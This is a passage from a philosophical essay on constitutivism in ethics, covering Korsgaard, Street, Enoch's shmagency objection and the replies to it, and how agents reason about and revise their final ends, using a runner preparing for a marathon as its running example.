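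Pauer-Studer makes a similar point about people who plan their crimes carefully. She also sees an inconsistency in Korsgaard's account. Korsgaard justifies morality by arguing that an autonomous will is one that follows the categorical imperative, but she explains evil by saying that a person can choose the wrong law, which implies that an autonomous will could adopt other laws.

Pauer-Studer replies to the problem of bad action by arguing that the categorical imperative is constitutive of morality, which is a social practice, and of being a moral agent, but not of agency as such. She considers the most important version of the imperative to be Kant's idea of a realm of ends, a community whose members live under common laws that all of them could accept. Respect for persons and acceptance of such laws are among the constitutive conditions of moral practice. The tests people apply to their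 maxims, such as asking whether everyone could act on them, are regulative rules that guide participants.

A basketball player who commits a foul is still playing basketball, but one who ignores the rules altogether is not. Likewise, someone who lies while accepting that lies need a justification has broken a regulative rule but is still a moral agent. If Leo rejects the idea that his sister has any claim on him, he may no longer be a moral agent, but he is still an agent and can be as clever and determined as before.

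Pauer-Studer describes wrongdoing much better than Korsgaard does, but she gives up the claim that agency itself excludes immoral ends. She says that we cannot and should not try to show that everyone is inescapably committed to morality. We can only give people reasons to join the practice, and her main one is that without common rules each of us would be at the mercy of other people's arbitrary choices. That is a good reason for most people, but it is less clear what it offers someone powerful enough to be safe without such rules. Pauer-Studer insists that the reason is more than self-interest, since it concerns our standing as persons whom others must respect. But an account of agency alone no longer explains why someone who cares only about being safe should want that standing.

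Herman offers a way to keep the stronger claim. She compares the will to a teacher's power to give grades. It is a power to grade by merit, but a teacher can also grade by whim or for bribes. Doing so misuses the power but still exercises it, so the bad grades are still grades. Similarly, a person who acts wrongly exercises a power that has the moral law as its standard. This allows for bad action without requiring wicked people to be disorganised. But we know that grades are supposed to reflect merit because schools set them up for that purpose. Nobody set up the will, so the Kantian still has to show that its standard is the moral law and not something weaker.

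### Street and the coherent Caligula

Sharon Street thinks the standard is much weaker. She agrees with Kantians that there are no normative truths independent of the standpoint of people who value things, but she thinks we can learn from the nature of valuing only how a person's values must fit together. According to Katsafanas, the features Street takes to be constitutive of valuing an end are valuing the necessary means to it, having a range of emotions connected with it, and experiencing particular things in the world as calling for particular responses. These features do not determine what a person values.

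Street also accepts that a person can't value something while thinking, in full awareness, that there is no reason at all to value it. This resembles the start of Korsgaard's regress, but Street denies that the regress leads to humanity. Ana can justify her running by her love of being outdoors, and that love by the peace it gives her after a week on the ward. She can test each of her values only by whether it coheres with the others, because if she set them all aside at once and asked whether she had a reason to value anything, she would have no standard for answering.

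According to Street, the claim that an agent "must" value humanity can mean two things. It may mean that there is an independent reason to value humanity, which would be realism, or it may describe what being an agent involves. It may be true that anyone who values nothing is not an agent, just as anyone who has no children is not a parent. But it doesn't follow that anyone has a reason to value something, or to have children.

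The most disturbing consequence of Street's view concerns Caligula, whom the philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined as a man who cares only about making other people suffer. He knows all the relevant facts, and his reasoning is flawless. He loves no one, doesn't want to be loved, and has no other value that torture would frustrate. He also does what his goal requires, such as building a prison or winning over a guard. Because his values cohere and he takes the means to his ends, Street says he makes no mistake. On her view, he has a reason to torture people, not just a desire to.

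This is easier to accept if we remember how unlike real people Caligula is. A cruel man usually also wants friends, or admires courage, or loves his children. If his cruelty conflicts with these values, then on Street's view he may be making a mistake by his own standards. Leo is probably like this. If he loves his sister and wants her to think well of him, he has reasons to let her finish her degree, whether or not he has noticed them. Street's view also doesn't require us to tolerate Caligula, since our own values give us excellent reasons to stop him and lock him up. She denies only that he must be mistaken about his own reasons.

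A Kantian will object that any account of reasons on which Caligula has a reason to torture has failed, and most people will agree. But constructivists can't appeal to the badness of torture as an independent fact, because they deny that there are such facts. They have to find grounds for condemning Caligula within his own standpoint, and the gaps in the three steps suggest that they have not yet found them.

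### The means to any end whatever

One Kantian reply starts from what Street accepts. The instrumental principle gives Ana a reason to train only because she has a particular end. But some means, such as being alive and having some freedom to act, may be necessary to every end. If so, every agent has a reason to secure them, whatever she values. This reason is instrumental because it rests on the instrumental principle, but it is also categorical because it doesn't depend on any particular end.

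According to the reply, Street must become either a Kantian or a sceptic about reasons. If she denies that the instrumental principle gives people reasons, she undermines her own account, which relies on the principle to explain how a person can make mistakes about what she values. Since realism has already been excluded, she then seems to become a sceptic about reasons in general. If she accepts that the principle gives people reasons, she must accept categorical reasons, and the Kantian project is at least coherent. That would remove much of the case for her own view, which she supports largely by arguing that Kantian arguments fail.

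Street can probably accept the second option without giving up much. The categorical reasons in the argument are weak. Someone who intends to kill himself must be alive to do it, but this gives him a reason to stay alive only until then. Different ends also require very different amounts of freedom, so the argument doesn't show how much freedom every agent has a reason to secure. And the wide-scope reading of the instrumental principle lets a person comply by giving up the end, so the reasons are inescapable only for someone who can't give up all her ends at once.

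These reasons mainly concern the agent's own life and freedom. Caligula has a reason to stay healthy and out of prison, but doing so makes him more dangerous to his victims. To show that he has a reason to spare them, the Kantian must also argue that an agent must respect in others whatever she must want for herself. The same step caused trouble in Leo's case. If Street accepts that every agent has a reason to preserve the means to her own ends, she accepts a categorical reason, but not one against any of the ends that Kantians most want to exclude.

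### What other constitutive aims imply about ends

Other constitutivists look for a feature of action that has more content than coherence but doesn't rely on Kant's moral law. David Velleman's account, as Katsafanas presents it, starts from the fact that people usually know what they are doing without observing themselves. Velleman explains this by a desire to understand one's own actions. When I want coffee, I expect myself to get some, and I do what I expect partly because I would be puzzled to find myself pouring the pot down the sink. If all action aims at self-understanding, we have reason to do what makes sense to us. This favours ends that fit the rest of a person's life, as the marathon fits Ana's. But it would also give Caligula reason to keep torturing people, because he understands himself well and a sudden act of kindness would make less sense to him.

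Katsafanas develops his own version from Friedrich Nietzsche in *Agency and the Foundations of Ethics* (2013). He argues that human actions spring from drives, which seek expression and are not satisfied by reaching a particular goal. A competitive person who wins a match soon looks for another opponent. He concludes that action aims at encountering and overcoming resistance, so we have some reason to prefer more challenging ends. Ana has a reason to choose the marathon over a jog round the park, though other values may outweigh it. He adds that action also aims at approval that would survive learning what moved us to act. This could count against a Caligula whose cruelty came from an envy he would be ashamed of, but not against one who would admit the envy without shame.

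Michael Smith asks what a fully rational agent would desire. According to Katsafanas, Smith thinks we can find out by bringing our judgements about particular cases and our general principles into agreement, and he once tentatively suggested that such an agent would want there to be as much happiness as possible. In later papers he argues that an ideal agent has, and fully exercises, the capacities to know the world and to satisfy its desires. Exercising one capacity can conflict with exercising the other, as when someone wants so badly to believe that he is loved that he ignores the evidence. An ideal agent must therefore strongly desire not to interfere with the exercise of its own rational capacities, and must also desire to help ensure that it has them.

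Smith extends these desires to the agent's future self, and then to everyone else, because he sees no relevant difference between them. If he is right, an ideal version of Caligula would want to help people and leave them free to think and act, so Caligula would have a reason not to torture anyone. Smith's theory is the only one of the three that clearly condemns Caligula's end, and it does so by extending its concern from the agent's own capacities to other people's. Caligula could reply that the difference between himself and his victims matters most to him.

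## Whether an agent can opt out of the norms of agency

*Agency, shmagency* (Enoch, 2006) grants that agency has whatever constitutive features constitutivists claim, and asks why anyone should care. Suppose a constitutivist finds a feature of agency that rules out torture. Caligula finds no mistake in the argument, but says that in that case he would rather not be an agent. He will go on building prisons and winning over guards, whether or not this counts as agency. Enoch argues that constitutivists can't answer him with their own resources.

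### Playing without a reason to play

A shmagent, in Enoch's sense, is very like an agent but lacks the feature from which the constitutivist derives norms. Korsgaard thinks that to act is to constitute oneself. In a speech that Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, quotes, the shmagent replies: "Perhaps I can't act without aiming at self-constitution, but why should I act?" The argument behind the speech goes roughly like this:

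1. Norms that come from the nature of agency apply only to agents.
2. So we can ask whether there is any reason to be an agent rather than a shmagent.
3. If the constitutivist answers by appealing to the norms of agency, she assumes the authority she was asked to establish. If she appeals to a reason that doesn't depend on agency, then agency is not the source of all reasons.
4. So the nature of agency can't by itself give norms their authority.

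Enoch supports this by comparing agency to games. *The Shmagency Question* (Silverstein, 2015) illustrates the comparison with a chess player whose building is about to collapse. Advancing the rook may still be the correct chess move, but the player should leave the building. The correct move matters to him only if he has a reason to be playing.

People can also find themselves in a game they never chose. Suppose Ana notices on her way home that she has been avoiding the cracks in the pavement. Her game has a rule and a way to lose, but she has no reason to play it, so she has no reason to lengthen her stride at the next crack. Discovering that she couldn't stop wouldn't give her one. In a later chapter, *Shmagency Revisited* (2010), Enoch says that the constitutive norms of agency may be as arbitrary as the desires we find ourselves with.

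Enoch allows that there may be an excellent reason to be an agent, so his objection is not scepticism about reasons. If there is such a reason, the norms of agency would matter, as the rules of chess matter to someone who has promised a friend a game. But constitutivists wanted to explain where all practical authority comes from, and this reason would have to come from something other than the norms of agency. Korsgaard's builder can still ask why he should build a house, even though he can't sensibly ask why a house should give shelter.

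### Ferrero: asking is already acting

Ferrero replies that agency differs from chess because nobody can step outside it to question it. Every other activity falls within agency, since playing chess, quitting and wondering whether to quit are all things an agent does. Wondering whether to play chess is not part of playing chess, but reflecting on agency is an exercise of agency, because someone who doubts whether to be an agent is asking for reasons and weighing them.

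A shmagent who really wants an answer is already an agent. One who is indifferent to reasons isn't asking for any, and Ferrero compares him to a parrot that has learned to recite Enoch's speech.

Enoch also imagined someone who admits that she can't leave the game of agency but plays it half-heartedly and under protest. A man with a gun to his head might treat chess this way, moving the pieces without trying to win. But Ferrero points out that the man is only pretending to play, and that he is pretending intentionally. Anyone who pretended to be an agent would also be acting intentionally, and would therefore be an agent.

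Ferrero concedes that people leave agency when they fall asleep or die, and that they can leave it deliberately, though someone who decides on suicide still has to take the means to it and is an agent until she dies. He doesn't try to derive any particular norm from agency, and he accepts that he has disarmed the sceptic without refuting him. An agent can also still ask whether she has a reason to go on being one. This looks circular, because she has to use the standards of agency to decide whether to keep following them. Ferrero answers that the standards of practical reasoning determine what counts as a good answer to her question, even if the answer is that she should stop, just as the rules of chess determine what counts as a legal move whether or not anyone has a reason to play.

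Ferrero also makes a more important concession. He distinguishes the general concept of agency, which covers acting on reasons and asking for them, from particular conceptions of it, such as Korsgaard's, and his argument shows only that we can't get outside agency in the general sense. Ferrero would say that a shmagent who deliberates and chooses but doesn't aim at self-constitution is an agent who disagrees with Korsgaard. This protects constitutivism as a strategy but not Korsgaard's version of it, because her critic can argue from inside agency without accepting her account of what agency is.

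### Inescapability and authority

*New Shmagency Worries* (Leffler 2019) quotes Enoch's rejoinder that we can't get from "you inescapably do this" to "you should do this". He thinks this is no better than inferring that you should do something from the fact that you do it. If Ana's habit of avoiding cracks in the pavement became a compulsion, she would have a problem, but still no reason to avoid them. Silverstein adds that inescapability usually makes questions about what one should do seem out of place. For example, there is no point in asking a man who has fallen off a cliff whether he should be falling.

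Enoch also complains that Ferrero treats the sceptic as an opponent to be silenced. Enoch thinks the shmagent only illustrates a problem that constitutivists have because of their own commitments, and showing that he is a hypocrite doesn't solve it. Enoch compares him to a philosopher who writes a paper arguing that nobody should write papers, who may look foolish but whose argument could still be sound.

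Leffler defends Ferrero on both points, arguing that inescapability was meant to show only that nobody can ask the question from outside agency, and that constitutivists are free to look elsewhere for an explanation of authority. This is fair to Ferrero, but it grants the point Enoch most needed, that our inability to step outside agency doesn't explain why its norms have authority over us. Ferrero's argument offers no other explanation.

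### Silverstein: two questions in one

Silverstein thinks constitutivists should stop talking about inescapability altogether, because agency is easy to escape, for example by taking a pill. He grants that we can leave agency intentionally only by acting, but he doesn't think this makes agency inescapable. He can likewise leave his office only by doing something in it, such as standing up, yet he is not trapped there.

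He argues instead that "Why should I be an agent?" is ambiguous. When an agent asks it, it is an ordinary practical question, such as whether to take a nap, have a general anaesthetic, or throw oneself on a grenade to save one's comrades. The norms of agency determine the answer, even when the answer is to stop being an agent. Suppose all action aimed at pleasure and the best action were the one that produced the most of it. People often enjoy themselves more when they aren't pursuing enjoyment, so this norm could favour suspending one's agency for the evening. Someone who did so would be following the norm, so their choice wouldn't discredit it.

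Silverstein thinks that when a being that is not an agent asks the question, it can't be asking about reasons for action, because it can't act. A sleeper becomes an agent again when he wakes up, but he doesn't wake up for a reason, and it would be absurd to insist that he have one. Enoch might say that shmagents have reasons for shmaction. Silverstein replies that he could just as well say that rocks perform "ractions", and nobody would conclude that we had overlooked rocks' reasons for performing them.

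This reply rests on Silverstein's claim that for something to be a reason for action *just is* for it to bear in the right way on the constitutive aim of action. Chess is different, because we can ask what someone has reason to do without thinking of her as a chess player. If Silverstein is right, the norms of agency don't need support from a reason to be an agent, and the regress stops.

This explains authority better than inescapability does, but it depends mostly on the claim about reasons. Enoch seems to think that a being could have reasons to behave in some way even if it couldn't reason its way to doing so. Silverstein answers that Enoch promised not to dispute the constitutivists' philosophy of action. But Enoch granted them an account of what agency is, and they still need an account of what reasons are. Silverstein reports that Enoch accepts in principle that someone might explain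 reasons in this way. Constitutivists would then have to supply the explanation and defend it against realists. Silverstein also says nothing here about what the norms of agency require, so his reply would help Street as much as Korsgaard.

### Paakkunainen: no reason required

The philosopher Hille Paakkunainen thinks both sides have worried too much about whether the shmagent's question makes sense. She is willing to grant that it does, and even that he has no reason to be an agent. Agents may still have reasons, just as someone who had no good reason to become a parent can still have reasons to feed her child.

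She supports this by arguing that a reason to be an agent would not help constitutivism. If it came from outside agency, it would defeat the constitutivist's ambition to explain all practical authority. If it came from agency, it would be one more reason of the kind the constitutivist was already trying to explain. So the constitutivist doesn't need such a reason, and step 3 of Enoch's argument is wrong to require one.

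This reply seems to me the most effective of the three against the argument as Enoch states it, but it doesn't refute the comparison with games. A move can be good as a chess move even if nobody has any reason to make it, and an action might similarly be good as an exercise of agency even if nobody has any reason to perform it. Paakkunainen accepts that constitutivists have to explain how being good in this sense gives someone a reason to perform the action, but she only sketches how they might do so.

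Leffler says her suggestion relies on the idea that things can be good as members of their kind, and he places it close to Michael Smith's view that our reasons depend on what a perfectly functioning agent would want. He thinks such views invite a new version of the objection because they don't explain why the agent has to be perfect. A knife, for example, can cut bread without being perfectly sharp. Similarly, an adviser might prefer lasagne to macaroni cheese, macaroni cheese to carbonara, and carbonara to lasagne, while always preferring bolognese to all three. Her preferences are incoherent, but the incoherence never affects what she would cook. Smith needs to explain why our reasons depend on the desires of a flawless adviser rather than on hers.

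### Martians and Saturnians

Ferrero doubts that a shmagent could be much like an agent. If agency is what makes our lives the way they are, he sees no reason to expect a being without it to behave similarly. Silverstein likewise compares shmagency to a game that is just like chess except that it has no pieces, no board and different rules. Leffler first extends the objection by describing some shmagents in detail and showing that they could be very like us.

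Leffler's Martians are intelligent and well informed. They weigh facts for and against what they might do, reach an overall verdict and act on it, and they can explain themselves when asked. Their behaviour comes from beliefs and desires, as Humeans think ours does. His Saturnians are similar, except that they have single states of mind that both represent the world and move them to act. Leffler stipulates that the categorical imperative has no part in the psychology of either group, so on Korsgaard's account they are not agents and have no reasons. Some people suspect that artificial systems could be like these imaginary beings.

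It is hard to believe that the Martians have no reasons. When one of them keeps away from a fire because it would hurt, the pain seems to count against going closer, just as it does for us. The Martians can also ask, from outside agency as Korsgaard understands it, whether they should become agents of her kind. Leffler accepts that beings who are already agents can't ask whether to be agents without exercising their agency, but the Martians were never agents in her sense. He also has an answer to Silverstein, since Martians, unlike rocks or sleepers, seem able to look for reasons. If the Martians do have reasons, constitutivism explains only some reasons. Leffler thinks it is then probably wrong about ours too, because we should want one explanation for both.

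A Kantian might reply that Martians have reasons of a different kind. Korsgaard says something like this about other animals, whose instincts serve them as principles. Leffler finds the reply disingenuous here, because he can stipulate that the Martians are as much like us as he likes. A better reply would be that he can't simply stipulate that the categorical imperative doesn't bind them. If a Martian gives pain the same weight whenever it comes up, perhaps it is already acting on a general principle, whether or not it thinks so. But that would establish only the first step of the Kantian argument, and it was the later steps that excluded Leo's and Caligula's ends.

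So Korsgaard faces a dilemma. If the Martians are agents, agency doesn't include a commitment to the moral law. If they aren't, some beings who aren't agents seem to have reasons, and Ferrero's argument doesn't apply to them. Evan Tiffany had already objected that the kind of agency we can't opt out of is too minimal to support strong norms. Leffler thinks this begs the question against constitutivists who hold that there is only one relevant kind of agency and that it involves a great deal. Tiffany's objection seems stronger than Leffler allows, because Ferrero's own argument covers only the general concept of agency. The other two replies could still defend a Kantian norm in principle. If the moral law were constitutive of acting for reasons, Caligula could not escape it by asking for a reason to be an agent. But the Martian example casts doubt on whether the moral law is constitutive in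 this way.

### Opting out of coherence

Leffler's second extension of the objection, in *Rationality, Shmationality* (2024), applies it to structural rationality, the kind of coherence among attitudes that the instrumental principle requires. Constitutivism looks attractive here because it might explain why Ana must be coherent without claiming that she has a reason to be. Raz and Kolodny deny that she has such a reason.

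Leffler says a constitutivist might be trying to explain why a norm *applies* to someone, or why it has *force* for her, meaning that she can't simply dismiss it. Philippa Foot thought that the rules of etiquette apply to people whether or not they care about them, but lack this force. Leffler argues that shmagents, beings very like agents who were never subject to the norms of coherence, are a problem for both explanations. On his view, if there could be such beings, it doesn't help that actual agents can't escape those norms.

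The Martians don't show this about the instrumental principle, because they want things, form beliefs about how to get them and act accordingly, so they do take means to their ends. A challenge to the principle would need a being that has something like ends but isn't committed to taking the means. Suppose Bea says that she will run a marathon in May. She can't do anything for the sake of the race, even keep the weekend free, without taking a means to it. If she never does anything for its sake, she doesn't have running it as an end and only says that she will. At most, Bea could take the means when she felt like it and, unlike Ana, see nothing wrong when she didn't.

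Bea may well be possible, and she can ask why she should have ends in Ana's sense. Ferrero's reply works better here than it did for the moral law, because an inquiry requires taking means to an end but doesn't obviously require respect for humanity. To find the answer, Bea has to keep to the question and do what is needed to answer it. If she drops it whenever her attention wanders, and sees nothing wrong with that, it is doubtful that she was trying to find out.

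The defender of the instrumental principle can also accept that the principle doesn't apply to Bea. It doesn't require anyone to have ends, and a being with no ends has nothing to make coherent. Paakkunainen's point is then enough to show that the principle can apply to Ana, who does have an end, even if nobody has a reason to be the kind of being that has ends. A Kantian can't make the same concession about Caligula, because the categorical imperative has to bind him whatever his ends are.

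None of these arguments shows that an agent has a reason to comply with the instrumental principle. Ferrero's isn't meant to, and Silverstein's and Paakkunainen's replies would need an account of reasons that constitutivists have yet to provide. Raz could therefore accept that the principle applies to Ana, much as the rules of etiquette apply to a dinner guest, and still deny that she has any reason to comply with it.

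## How an agent can revise its ends by reasoning

By February, Ana's knee aches, she hardly sees her friends, and she is wondering whether to give up running altogether. The instrumental principle doesn't settle this, because she can satisfy it either by training or by dropping the marathon. If she ran only to keep fit, she could ask whether swimming would work as well, which is a question about means. But she runs for its own sake, and many philosophers have thought that we can't reason about whether to keep ends of that kind.

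Aristotle wrote in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that we deliberate "not about ends, but about means". A doctor, for example, does not deliberate about whether to cure his patient. Bertrand Russell, quoted in Schmidtz's *Choosing Ends* (2008), wrote more bluntly that reason has "nothing whatever to do with the choice of ends".

Aristotle may have thought we can reason about our ends, even though he denied that we deliberate about them. Cammack (2013), in *Aristotle's Denial of Deliberation about Ends*, argues that by deliberation Aristotle meant only working out what to do about matters within our power, which is why nobody deliberates about the solstices or how the Scythians should govern themselves. Aristotle thought our ends come from nature and not from individual choice, but he also thought we can examine and define them, and he used other verbs for that.

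Russell's claim needs a different defence, and the usual one is that reasons depend on desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that on this view, thinking about which final ends to pursue is little more than finding out what one wants. But Ana already knows what she wants. On sunny Sundays she wants to run for the rest of her life, and on wet Mondays she wants never to run again. To decide whether running deserves so much of her week, she thinks about running and its effect on her life, not about how strong her desires are. She also thinks she could get the answer wrong. A Humean can say that she is predicting what she would want after calm reflection, but this doesn't explain how she should reflect.

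### Working out what the end is

People often have an end without knowing what would count as achieving it. In *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, a paper from the 1970s, David Wiggins pointed out that someone who wants an interesting job or a good holiday may have to decide what would count as one for her, rather than look for something that would *cause* one. Philosophers call this specifying an end. Ana, for example, might have started with the vague end of taking her running seriously, which could mean running a marathon, getting faster over ten kilometres, or coaching the juniors at her club.

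Aurel Kolnai contradicted Aristotle in the title of his paper *Deliberation is of Ends*, which Cammack cites for the view that ends are all we choose. Richardson (1994) argues that we can determine our ends rationally, and specification is central to his work. In a review of Richardson's *Practical Reasoning About Final Ends*, Garver describes a person who first wants his country to be secure, which could happen without him, and then comes to want to act courageously for its own sake. His new end is narrower, and he can achieve it himself.

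When Ana decides what taking her running seriously amounts to, she also decides what will count as success. If it means coaching, her own slow times are no longer a failure. An instrumentalist will say that she is still reasoning about means, since a means can help to constitute an end as well as cause it. Schmidtz gives the example of someone who wants aerobic exercise and chooses between running two miles and using a stationary bicycle by asking which is easier on the knees and whether the noise will bother the neighbours. Ana's case is different because the person in his example already knows what counts as exercise.

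If we stretched the word "means" to cover this too, the claim that we reason only about means would be true because it no longer ruled anything out. Cammack's objection to some readers of Aristotle applies equally well here. If deciding what the end is counts as deliberating about what leads to the end, there is no distinction left between the two.

### Making ends fit together

Ana still needs a way to choose between specifications. Richardson's dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, proposes that a person should specify an end so that it fits best with all her other ends. Suppose Ana's long Sunday runs take up the only day she can see her father. She could give up one, or she could reconsider what she wants from each. If she values talking with her father more than having Sunday lunch with him, he could cycle beside her for the last ten miles.

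Henry Sidgwick thought that practical reasoning needed something like a single scale for comparing ends as different as running and family, along with a few general principles from which everything else would follow. In a passage that Garver quotes, Richardson replies that Sidgwick confused how general a judgement is with how much authority it has. Some of our firmest judgements are about particular cases. Ana may be certain that she shouldn't have missed her father's seventieth birthday for a race, and much less certain of any principle about how to weigh sport against family. She can revise her more general ends in the light of that judgement.

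Instrumentalists can accept some reasoning of this kind. *The Extended Theory of Instrumental Rationality* discusses a theory that includes a principle of coherence. If I realise that I can't both swim in a race and watch a football match that is on at the same time, I will give up one of them. But the principle doesn't settle which one. An instrumentalist might add that I should keep whichever leaves more of my ends satisfied. Korsgaard objects that this is a further principle. It also assumes a fixed list of ends to count, and Ana is changing which ends are on her list.

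A more serious problem is that the best fit depends on circumstances. *Practical Reasoning Through Coherent Goal Specification* (2001) warns that even minor changes can radically alter what is most coherent, so a person who seeks only coherence may never stop pursuing it. Swimming might be the best fit for Ana in March, and a choir the best fit in April after the hospital introduces a new rota. So coherence among ends needs some stability over time. Coherence also doesn't show that the ends are worth having, since Street's Caligula has perfectly coherent ends.

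### Learning that an end was not worth having

Suppose Ana runs a half-marathon in preparation for May. She has imagined that finishing a race would feel wonderful, but she finishes in a good time and feels little. The same thing happens three weeks later. She concludes that racing is less worthwhile than she had thought, although she still likes running.

Elijah Millgram defended this sort of reasoning in his dissertation, *Instrumental and Non-Instrumental Practical Reasoning* (1991), where he discusses attending to pleasure as a way to find out which things are desirable in themselves. He also argues that people can learn what the objects of their desires really are, and so discover that those objects are incompatible. For example, Ana might want to be both a serious runner and easy-going company, and find out only by training that serious running involves turning down many invitations.

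Ana can treat her lack of pleasure as evidence that finishing races matters less than she supposed. An instrumentalist might say that her real end was pleasure and that she has found racing to be a poor means to it, but she may never have been racing for the pleasure. Similarly, when I sniff the milk before putting it in my tea, I treat the smell as evidence about the milk, and it would be odd to say that my end was a pleasant smell.

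The instrumentalist could say instead that the two races only weakened Ana's desire, but that doesn't account for the mistakes she might make. If she ran both races after a week of night shifts, she has drawn her conclusion too quickly, whereas a desire that merely fades is not a conclusion. A careful Humean can account for such mistakes by saying that Ana is trying to find out what she would want if she were rested and well informed. The two sides would then give her much the same advice. They would still disagree about whether her disappointment is evidence about racing or about herself, and I don't think the example settles that.

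### Choosing something to live for

Schmidtz accepts the ordinary account of means and ends, and argues that it already allows us to choose final ends rationally. His example is Kate, who as a teenager has no idea what she wants to do with her life but wants to do *something*. She settles on becoming a surgeon, and in time she pursues surgery for its own sake. Schmidtz calls her earlier end of settling on a career a maieutic end, from the Greek for midwifery, because she achieves it by acquiring other ends.

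Schmidtz argues that surgery can be a final end for Kate even if she chose it as a means to having a career, because her reason for *choosing* an end can differ from her reason for *pursuing* it. If she had become a surgeon only for prestige and then stopped caring about prestige, she would have lost her reason to go on. But once she has settled on surgery, she has achieved the end of settling on a career, and she can stop having that end while still having surgery as an end. She regains the end of settling on a career only if she rejects surgery and longs for something new.

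Schmidtz thinks that choosing a career or a spouse also serves a more general end, which is to have something to live for. This is means-end reasoning about which end to choose, not how to pursue it. He suggests that the structure can support itself. We start with an instinct to survive, and having things to live for strengthens our will to survive. Once we have them, survival is no longer just something we happen to want, because we need to be alive to pursue them.

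For Ana, this means that giving up running might leave a gap, which gives her a reason to look for a replacement. That reason doesn't yet settle whether she should choose the cello or the garden. Schmidtz says that people assess new ends partly against ends they never chose, such as surviving and being good at what they do, and that they often grow into a commitment through habit rather than a single decision. But many ends could give a person something to live for, including terrible ones like Caligula's.

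### Reath on ends that morality leaves open

Kantians want reason to do more than this, but they don't claim that it determines which hobbies are worthwhile. Reath, in *Setting Ends for Oneself through Reason*, considers ends that reason leaves optional, such as learning to bake bread or improving one's Italian. He divides setting such an end into what he calls the evaluative moment and the moment of commitment.

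In the first, a person asks whether the end is worth adopting. Reath takes his account of this from Thomas Hill, who thinks she is trying to justify the end to herself. She should therefore consider whether she will be satisfied, now and later, with the kind of person the commitment makes her. Reath adds that she should give some weight to what other people think, because others should be able to appreciate a worthwhile end even if it wouldn't suit them. He thinks these constraints come from the constitutive aim of assessing ends, so they apply to anyone who is really trying to find out whether an end is worth pursuing.

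This isn't means-end reasoning, since Ana isn't asking what running will lead to. A realist will object that her satisfaction is arbitrary unless running is already worthwhile. Reath answers that nothing independent of this kind of reflection fixes what counts as a good reason. We start with features of an end that attract us, and they become good reasons if they hold up under scrutiny. This view doesn't require independent facts about value, but it makes a great deal depend on what a person can be satisfied with. Reath accepts that a criminal might be satisfied with the cunning and courage his crimes require, but replies that an end must also meet moral criteria to be fully good. The assessment of optional ends therefore can't by itself exclude wicked ones.

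When Ana then commits to the marathon as her end, Reath says, she gives herself a further reason to pursue it, much as a promise gives her a reason to do what she promised. This looks like the bootstrapping problem with the narrow reading of the instrumental principle, but Reath thinks he avoids it because a "reason of commitment" does not add to the merits of the end. Such a reason is closer to one of Broome's requirements, and it lasts only until she withdraws the commitment.

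### Stepping back from a desire

Before Ana can assess her desire to run, she has to stop simply acting on it. Korsgaard describes this as backing up from an impulse until it no longer dominates, and then asking whether it gives one a reason to act. As Pendlebury (2025) discusses in *The Kantian's Desire*, the otherwise sympathetic philosophers Matthew Boyle, Kyla Ebels-Duggan and Richard Moran object that this picture makes desires look like alien forces that have nothing to do with reason. It is then hard to see why desires should count even as *candidates* for reasons. They prefer to think of our desires as already expressions of reason, rather like judgements that something is worth doing.

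Pendlebury thinks they have misidentified the problem. A desire can come from outside reason and still matter in deliberation, provided that something about reason makes it matter. He argues that for Kant, this something is the end of happiness, which every finite rational being necessarily has. Animals have needs and desires too, but we are also aware that we have a whole life to live, so we have to fit our desires together over time. Pendlebury describes happiness as a "big end with little ends in it". Ana's desire to run and her desire to stay in bed are each a proposal for one of the little ends.

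On this reading, much of her deliberation is specification again, because she is working out what her happiness will consist of. She is free to choose the particular ends that make up her happiness, subject to the moral law, but she can't reason her way out of having happiness as an end. To give it up, she would have to stop caring about her future in the way that a rational being does.

Korsgaard can't accept this solution as it stands, because she thinks an end we had by necessity would make us unfree. She has to rely instead on the principles by which we select our ends, and Pendlebury doubts that these explain why desires matter. She describes an agent as essentially effective and autonomous, and neither feature seems to require attention to what one wants. He suggests she could add that the will is partly a capacity to secure what is good for us, and that our desires point us towards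 it. He finds material for this view in her later work, but no explicit statement of it. Without such an addition, it isn't clear what Ana can still reason with after she has stepped back.

### When the training becomes unpleasant

If reasoning can lead Ana to adopt an end, it can also lead her to abandon it. Garver suggests that some people may prefer to accept their ends without any reason, so that no later argument can undermine them. Ana faces a more ordinary problem at six on a sleety February morning, when she could satisfy the instrumental principle by giving up the marathon. If she can do that whenever training is unpleasant, it seems doubtful that she ever willed the marathon.

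Korsgaard's answer in her 1997 paper follows from her view that to will an end is to make oneself its cause. Laziness, fear and low spirits will each tempt Ana to skip training before May, and if she gives in every time, she isn't directing what she does. Reath attributes to Korsgaard the idea that a person who wills an end gives herself a law to pursue it, though on Korsgaard's view Ana is bound to train only while she wills the marathon.

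Suppose Ana took up running because she enjoyed it, but no longer does. Reath thinks this may be a good reason to give up her end of running the marathon, but it doesn't excuse her from acting on that end while she still has it. So she can get up and run, or seriously reconsider the marathon, but she can't stay in bed because she isn't in the mood and still count herself as someone who will run it in May.

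Ana could still drop the marathon at six, take it up again over breakfast, and never have an end without intending the means. She needs a norm about *when* to reconsider. Michael Bratman offered one in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). We make plans because we have little time to think and need to coordinate with other people and with our own later selves, and plans would be useless for this if we reopened them all the time. Bratman therefore evaluates a person's habits of reconsidering by whether they serve her well in the long run. By that standard, Ana should think again when a doctor tells her something new about her heart, but not every time the alarm goes off, even if doing so would have led her to a better decision on one particular morning. In later work, Bratman added that whether she would regret giving in can also matter. If Ana knows that in May she will be glad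 if she kept going and sorry if she didn't, that counts against changing her plan for an hour in bed.

Bratman and Korsgaard defend stability for different reasons. In his 1987 book, Bratman defends it because it helps creatures with limited time and many projects. A being that could instantly rethink everything would need it less. Korsgaard thinks that some stability is part of what it is to will something. A modest form of her claim seems right. A person who *would* have dropped the marathon on the first cold morning, whatever she said in October, hadn't decided to train through a winter. But someone can make a real decision and lose heart in February, just as someone can make a sincere promise and break it.

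### Three ways an end can go

Ana might stop intending to run the marathon for a reason, for no reason, or because of something that merely happens to her. In all three cases she satisfies the instrumental principle once she no longer has that end, but other norms distinguish between the cases.

Suppose first that she opens the cardiologist's letter and gives up the marathon because of it. She violates no constitutive norm by doing so. If she concludes from the letter that she *ought* to stop, it would even be incoherent for her to keep intending to run.

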